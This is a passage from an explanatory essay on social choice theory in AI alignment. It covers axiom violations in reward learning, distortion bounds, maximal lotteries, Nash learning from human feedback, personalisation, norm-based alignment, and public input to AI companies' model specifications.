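The weights still depend on what counts as similar. Two answers may share almost all their words but recommend opposite things, and a map based on wording would place them close together. Somebody has to choose a map that distinguishes the differences people care about from those they don't.

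### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

A real reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates each score from the answer's features instead of setting it freely. This limits the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers at points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. If the line represents length and the score is length times some weight, either the longest or the shortest answer comes first, and the middle one can't, even if every rater likes it best.

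In that example the formula can't represent anybody's ranking. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when the formula can represent each rater's ranking perfectly, the best-fitting reward can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This violates the Pareto condition, which the Borda rule satisfies. The proof covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, and applies to the Bradley-Terry method and a wide class of similar ones.

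In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use an example with only one rater to explain what goes wrong. In this version, the rater cares twice as much about accuracy as about detail. The table gives both features relative to answer B.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
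| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose the squares of the two features' weights must add up to 1. The best fit then puts a weight of about 1.00 on detail and only 0.06 on accuracy. A differs from the other two answers mainly in detail, so a large weight on detail lets the model predict both of A's wins with confidence. B and C are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit. The model therefore ranks B above C, although the only rater prefers C.

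When raters disagree, fitting keeps the weights small without an imposed limit, because large weights would make the model confidently wrong about some raters' preferences. In an example by Ge and colleagues, two camps of raters have mostly opposite preferences over six answers, three of which are near-copies of the other three. Both camps prefer one of the copies to its original, but the fitted reward ranks the original higher.

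Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still arise when the reward is a more flexible formula, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of a certain kind. They could rule it out for weighted sums only under idealised conditions, in which the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Developers can't fully meet those conditions, but they could get closer by choosing more carefully which answers raters compare.

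Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score depart from the formula during fitting. They look for the smallest total departure that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, since majority preferences can form cycles. These departures can't help score new answers, so a second version also penalises the formula for each preference it gets wrong. On real data that recorded each rater's choices separately, this version's formula violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than the usual method did.

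Hollender and Kraiczy think these violations matter more when developers train a system on a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, than when they use large groups of raters, who are seldom unanimous. Each principle acts like a voter. An answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward, which nobody could defend as a compromise.

### Better features reveal more conflict

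Adding features lets a reward model distinguish more answers, but it can also reveal conflicting preferences that no single score can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) illustrates this with three answers that form a majority cycle, like that of Condorcet's three voters. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

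If the model's features don't distinguish the first answer from the third, it must give them equal scores and wrongly predict an even split between them. If the model can distinguish all three answers, it still can't reproduce the two-thirds majorities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires a lead of log 2, or about 0.69 points. The first answer would have to score 0.69 points above the second, the second 0.69 above the third, and the third 0.69 above the first, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

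Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from forcing people's combined preferences into a single score. As the model gets more features, the first part shrinks and the second tends to grow. They found this pattern in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and people's judgments of chatbot answers, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

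Extra features can always go unused, so they can't make a model's best possible fit worse. Any rise in the total must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or measured the models. The rise in the second part is more informative, because it means that a developer who improves the features will eventually be left with errors caused by people's disagreement, which better features can't remove.

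### What comparisons can't tell us

Even perfect data about which answers people prefer would leave out how much they care. Suppose a user asks for a lamb recipe, and two answers differ only in the order of the steps. Nobody minds which one the chatbot gives, so raters pick each half the time. Now suppose the answers differ in whether they mention the suffering of lambs. Half the raters feel strongly that the chatbot should mention it, and the other half feel just as strongly that it should not, so each answer again wins half the time. If each rater makes only one comparison, the data are the same in both cases, and so are the rewards.

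The difference matters to anyone who cares how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues imagine one answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. A single comparison from each person isn't enough to tell the two answers apart.

The average reward can also be impossible to recover from people's combined comparisons. Suppose two people together pick *y* over *z* 60% of the time. If each of them picks it 60% of the time, *y* is worth 0.41 points more than *z* to both. But if one picks it 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, *y* is worth 6.91 points more to the first person and 1.38 points less to the second, an average of 2.76 points more. As the first person's choices approach certainty, the average grows without limit while the combined win rate stays at 60%. Procaccia and colleagues proved that for any method of learning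 rewards and any size of error, there are two people whose average reward the method gets wrong by at least that much.

Asking each person more than one question helps reveal how raters differ. In the lamb example, a rater who objects to one mention of suffering will probably object to another, whereas an indifferent rater's choices will show no pattern. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But the standard process pools the comparisons without recording who made them, so it loses the pattern in each person's choices.

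### How much welfare the method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility can be lost because of this missing information. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and that these utilities are comparable between people. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

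The result depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. A person picks *y* over *z* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))</sup>), where *u* is her utility. When β is large, she almost always picks the answer she likes better, even if the difference is small.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

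*d* = (β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)

when there are many possible answers. The Borda rule's distortion is at most *d*<sup>2</sup>. For large β, it is at least about β, or twice the unavoidable minimum.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion for any method (*d*) | Upper limit for the Borda rule (*d*<sup>2</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
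| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

People who choose more reliably get worse results because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. When β is small, someone who cares more about a difference is noticeably more likely to choose accordingly, so the win rates contain information about strength. Most of that information is lost when β is large, because a mild preference and a strong one then lead to nearly the same choices.

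The minimum comes from examples like this one, with β = 5. One special answer has a utility of 1 for about 20% of people and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has a utility of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for everyone else. The minority nearly always picks the special answer and the majority picks it only 38% of the time, so the special answer wins half its comparisons overall, as does every other answer. Its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the comparisons don't show which answer is special.

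The Borda limit in the table applies only if developers put no limit on how far training can move the language model from its earlier behaviour. In practice they do limit this, and the loss can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers.

| Answer | Utility to one person in 5,000 | Utility to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

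Suppose also that raters compare A and B almost only with C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because it has a few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher score than A. C scores highest, but if the language model almost never produced C before, the restriction prevents it from starting now. Training pushes it towards B instead, even though A would have given people about 500 times as much utility on average.

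This case is contrived because raters constantly see C, which the language model hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can get when answers appear in the comparison data as often as in the model's own output. Their results describe what a method can guarantee and don't measure how it usually performs.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found much smaller losses in an experiment based on people's actual ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure how well the result served different groups. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group could have had 1.28 times as much utility from its own best mix. When the mix could depend on a person's group, the figure fell to 1.08. The shared mix came from Nash learning,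 which doesn't use a reward model, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the loss from a single reward. It does suggest that giving everyone the same thing moderately reduces some groups' utility, at least when the choice is between four coffees.

### The rule inside the training method

Because a reward model gives each answer a number, its ranking is always consistent, whether the raters are Condorcet's three voters, the people split over the lamb recipe, or anyone else. This consistency comes from the method, so it is not evidence that the raters agreed or would accept the result.

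Training can also make a language model strongly favor an answer that scored only slightly higher. In the example with five raters, B scored 0.31 points more than A. If the model gave A and B equally often before training, and the developers set *k* to 10, it will give B about 21 times as often as A afterward, even though 60% of the raters preferred A.

A small change in how the developers prepare the data would reverse this. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers, then fit the reward to the results as if everyone had agreed. This replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats by majority. A beats both B and C, so it comes first.

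*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that training objectives act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the standard method largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. A town that adopted the Borda rule for its elections would probably debate it first, and the losers would know which rule had defeated them. An engineer training a reward model may clean up the data by majority vote without realising that this changes the voting rule, and so decides whether A or B wins. The two raters who ranked A last, or the three who ranked it first, could not tell from the chatbot's answers why they had lost.

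## Training methods that do not force one ranking

A reward model has to put all answers on one scale, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Developers can avoid the single scale by working directly with the pairwise preferences and letting the language model vary its answers. This approach draws on the theory of maximal lotteries, which the mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s.

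### A game between two answers

In a two-player game, each player secretly picks an answer, and may do so at random with any probabilities she likes. Her score is the majority margin, which is the share of people who prefer her answer minus the share who prefer her opponent's. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that gives her an expected score of at least zero, whatever her opponent does. At least one always exists.

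With Condorcet's three voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one third. A player picks the three answers with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and wants to avoid losing on average against any opponent. Against an opponent who always picks A, she gains a third when she picks C and loses a third when she picks B, so she needs *c* ≥ *b*. Likewise, she needs *a* ≥ *c* against B and *b* ≥ *a* against C. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so she picks each answer one third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

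Maximal lotteries can give surprising results when margins are unequal. In an earlier cycle, A beat B by five votes, B beat C by three and C beat A by one. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/9, B 1/9 and C 5/9. C is the most likely winner because only B beats it, and B is a risky choice since A beats B by so much. The method that discards the narrowest victory, C's over A, instead leaves A undefeated.

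If one answer beats every other by majority, the only maximal lottery is to pick it every time. For the five raters whose Borda winner was B, this means always giving A, which three of them like best. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same pattern by training copies of a small language model on 2,048 simulated choices between colours. The model trained with the standard method named the Borda winner almost every time, while the one trained with a method based on maximal lotteries named the majority's favourite. When they removed the least popular colour, the standard method switched to the majority's favourite too. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, but the standard method settled on green, even though the preferences favoured no colour.

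### Training a model against itself

A chatbot has too many possible answers to list them all and solve the game directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to a whole model. Developers first train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Because it compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, it can represent a cycle. Developers then use it to compare the language model's answers with those from other versions of the same model, and train the language model to give winning answers more often, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without that penalty, the goal is a model whose answers win at least half the time on average against those of any other model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that such a model follows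 a maximal lottery.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning also guarantees the lowest distortion of any method when each person makes one comparison. If β is 5, for example, the best possible average utility is at most 2.53 times the average utility under Nash learning.

The proof is short, and Brodkey and colleagues extend it to groups. If a person values one answer at *u* and another at *v*, both between 0 and 1, then with β = 5 her chance of picking the first minus her chance of picking the second is at most 2.5*u* − 0.987*v*. The 2.5 is the fastest rate at which this margin can grow with the difference in utility, and 0.987 is the margin when the difference is 1. Suppose the first answer comes from the Nash model and the second is the best answer for people on average. People pick the Nash model's answer at least as often as the other, so 2.5 times its average utility must be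 at least 0.987 times the best average utility. The best average utility is therefore at most 2.5/0.987, or about 2.53, times the Nash model's.

The guarantee still holds when developers limit how far training can move the model. In the earlier example, this limit led the standard method to favour an answer that only one person in 5,000 liked. Nash learning instead compares the two available answers directly. About 73% of people's choices between them favour the better one, so training pushes the model towards it.

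### Too much randomness, or too little

A random answer may satisfy few people. When a model draws a colour at random from a symmetric cycle, two-thirds of people would prefer one particular other colour, whichever it draws. A user who asks the same question twice may also get opposite advice. Defenders can reply that any fixed answer also satisfies few people, and disappoints the same people every time. That defence works for colours, but not for a hospital assistant whose advice on whom to treat first changes from hour to hour.

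The lottery can select a compromise. If every voter in Condorcet's example ranked a fourth answer second, that answer would beat each of the others by two votes to one, and the lottery would always choose it.

Other critics think that Nash learning doesn't randomise enough. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers that split people almost evenly. If 50.1% prefer the first, then without a penalty both the standard method and Nash learning always give the first. A tiny shift in opinion would reverse this. Adding a near-duplicate answer could also reverse it, although exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries. If A beats B by 50.1% to 49.9%, and somebody adds a rewording of B that ties with B and beats A by the same margin, the lottery goes from always choosing A to never choosing it.

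Kim and colleagues would rather give each answer roughly in proportion to how many people like it best. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite answer, does this exactly. It also gives people no reason to lie, since a person's report matters only if she is picked. But pairwise comparisons don't always reveal people's favourites. Suppose half the people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet A is the favourite of half the people in the first case and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out what share of people could favour each answer, given the comparisons, and choose probabilities that give each group of people with the same favourite at least a certain fraction of its share.

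Proportional answers protect minorities, including harmful ones such as the 1% in Cederborg's example who want to create hell for everyone else. Random dictatorship also never selects a compromise that everyone ranks second.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, suggest giving several answers and letting the user choose. If three answers come from the same source, each is equally likely to be a user's favourite, so any two of them include the favourite two thirds of the time. Cai and Zheng proved that developers can train a model whose two answers do at least this well against any rival model's single answer. With *k* answers, the guarantee is *k*/(*k* + 1), and no method can guarantee more. Nash learning can't guarantee much more than one half, however many answers it offers, because it may give the majority's favourite each time. Cai and Zheng use a game with *k* +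 1 players to keep the answers varied. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also extends Nash learning to many players, and reports better results than earlier methods at reasoning and following instructions.

### Serving people separately

When people can each have a different answer, a developer may not need to combine their preferences. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, half of users value one answer at 1 and a second answer at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Choosing between the answers at random, with the same probabilities for every user, gives an average utility of one half, while giving each user their favourite gives 1.

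Training a separate model for each person would cost too much, and most people provide too few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few common reward models and estimate, from a handful of choices, which mixture suits each user. Brodkey and colleagues rely on groups that developers already know about. These groups can overlap, since a user may be a nurse, a parent and a beginner at chess. Ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to learn separately. Brodkey's method keeps a lottery for each group, blends the lotteries of the groups a user belongs to, and updates those lotteries from the user's one comparison. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. A group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer loses almost nothing, provided the model is free to give it.

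Developers who don't know the groups can model a spread of opinions instead. One method fits a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices match people's. If 70% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, reward models with about 70% of the total weight will score the blunt answer higher. Each reward model has a consistent ranking, and the differences between the models show the disagreement. Developers can then show users several answers, look for common ground, or pick a reward model at random.

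These methods suit private tasks. For example, a lamb recipe can mention the suffering of lambs for one cook and omit it for another. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, so some researchers want to limit personalisation.

Personalisation can't decide which patient gets a kidney, one of the problems that Wojtowicz and colleagues study using people's actual preferences. If Ann would give the kidney to the youngest patient and Ben would give it to the one who has waited longest, a hospital that knows both preferences still has only one kidney to give. Even a chatbot's private answer to one user can affect something that other people care about. For example, Chris's chatbot could help him design a domino tower when Dorothy wants nobody to build one. A developer who lets each user's preferences govern that user's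 chatbot has in effect adopted Dworkin's proposal to ignore preferences about other people's lives.

For shared decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. A limit of 5 units would protect Jones, who had to suffer 10 units of pain to spare a hundred others 1 unit each, but a limit of 15 would not, so somebody has to choose the limit. They also consider holding a separate vote on each decision, which gives people no reason to exaggerate. But separate majority votes on pairs of options can form a cycle.

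### Finding out how strongly people feel

To limit harm or add up utilities, a developer has to know how much people gain and lose, and asking each person for a second comparison can help. The earlier pair picked *y* over *z* 60% of the time on average, either because both did so 60% of the time or because one did so 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%. If the developer asks each of them two very similar questions, the probability that a person picks *y* both times is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in the first case and averages about 52% in the second. The developer can therefore tell the cases apart by recording which answers came from the same person.

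Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't help a method that pools them. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda rule and maximal lotteries face the same lower bound on distortion even if each person makes many comparisons, because both rules use only the overall win rates.

Researchers can also ask people to pick the best of three answers. This would distinguish the two populations that could not be told apart in Kim and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, because half the people in one would pick A and nobody in the other would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions, best-of-three questions reveal essentially everything about the distribution of people's utilities. Response times are a less reliable measure, since a quick choice may reflect carelessness as well as a strong preference.

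These methods still face the problem of comparing how much different people care. Both Gölz et al. and Brodkey et al. assume that everyone's choices follow their utilities equally closely. Suppose Ann and Ben care equally, but Ann chooses more consistently. A model fitted under this assumption will overestimate how much Ann cares relative to Ben, and asking them more questions of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

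Even with perfect information about utilities, someone has to choose a standard for combining them. Three common standards can favour three different answers.

| Answer | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Product | Utility of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Adding the utilities favours X, multiplying them favours Y, and looking only at the worse-off person favours Z. Economists call the product Nash welfare. Tripling all of Ben's utilities doesn't change which answer has the highest product, so nobody has to decide how his units compare with Ann's. But somebody has to decide what counts as zero for each of them, because adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities would make X the winner.

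### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. A rater may pick an answer because it is more honest or more polite, or just because she likes it, and the usual methods don't distinguish these reasons. Combined preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what is good for people or acceptable to them. The paper proposes that each AI system follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. An AI tutor, for example, should help a student learn even if the student would rather have the finished homework. A system that helps novelists can follow other norms, so no single ranking has to cover every use of AI.

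In December 2025, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed "thick models of value" in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that preferences don't include the reasons behind them. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may be enjoying her friends' news or may be addicted, and her choices look the same either way. Written principles, meanwhile, can be too vague to settle what to do. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot instructed to be helpful might provide them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

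Edelman and colleagues would restrict what counts as a value or a norm without deciding which ones people should hold. A value might have to be part of living well rather than just a means to something else. A norm might have to come from a real social practice, or help people live together. They also want a way to judge whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by addressing something the old one missed.

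In moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing the words, rather than whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice". They may answer that they would try to be kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion could agree on that, and their agreement would help a chatbot respond, though it wouldn't settle what abortion law a legislature should pass.

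Norms can also conflict. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a broader value can sometimes resolve the conflict. For example, respect for the other person may explain when honesty should come before tact. This often works for conflicts within one person's values, but it is less likely to help the townspeople who want a wild wood and a formal garden in the same place. Halpern and colleagues point out that written principles are themselves a product of aggregation, and that somebody must use discretion when those principles conflict.

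A negotiation, too, needs rules about who takes part, whether everyone must consent, and what happens if the talks fail. If everyone must consent, anyone who prefers the fallback can get it by refusing to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that people who exchange reasons will have fewer conflicts left to settle, which seems likely when they disagree about facts or are repeating slogans. Thick models may help with that, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on them is still mostly theoretical.

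### What AI companies ask the public

AI companies write down how they want their models to behave, and some have asked the public for help. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot or added their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) explains how researchers used such rules to train a model. Edelman and colleagues argue that one statement from this exercise, that the AI should be fun, cannot be usefully applied.

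OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company said it wanted much broader public input and mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Model Spec, and says the company made changes based on the disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

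The Model Spec also has a rule of priority. Its hierarchy gives developers and users a good deal of control but keeps critical safety measures in place, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. The hierarchy resembles the rule under which Dorothy decides every pair of options she cares about and Chris decides the rest.

In late 2025, Anthropic ran a much larger survey, of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026). Of the respondents, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, 64% feared that people would lose their jobs to AI, and 56% feared that people would come to depend on it for thinking. These figures show which concerns are common. Hardly anyone opposes curing diseases, though, and a developer can't use the figures to decide what to do when two users want opposite things.

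*Claude's constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to think and behave. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, with contributions from many other people and several Claude models. A few authors can make a document more coherent than a vote among thousands would, but its readers then depend on those authors' judgment about conflicts.

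A company that surveys the public must still make a similar decision. If respondents to OpenAI's survey had split evenly over whether a chatbot should mention the suffering of lambs, the company's staff would have had to choose a side or let each user decide.
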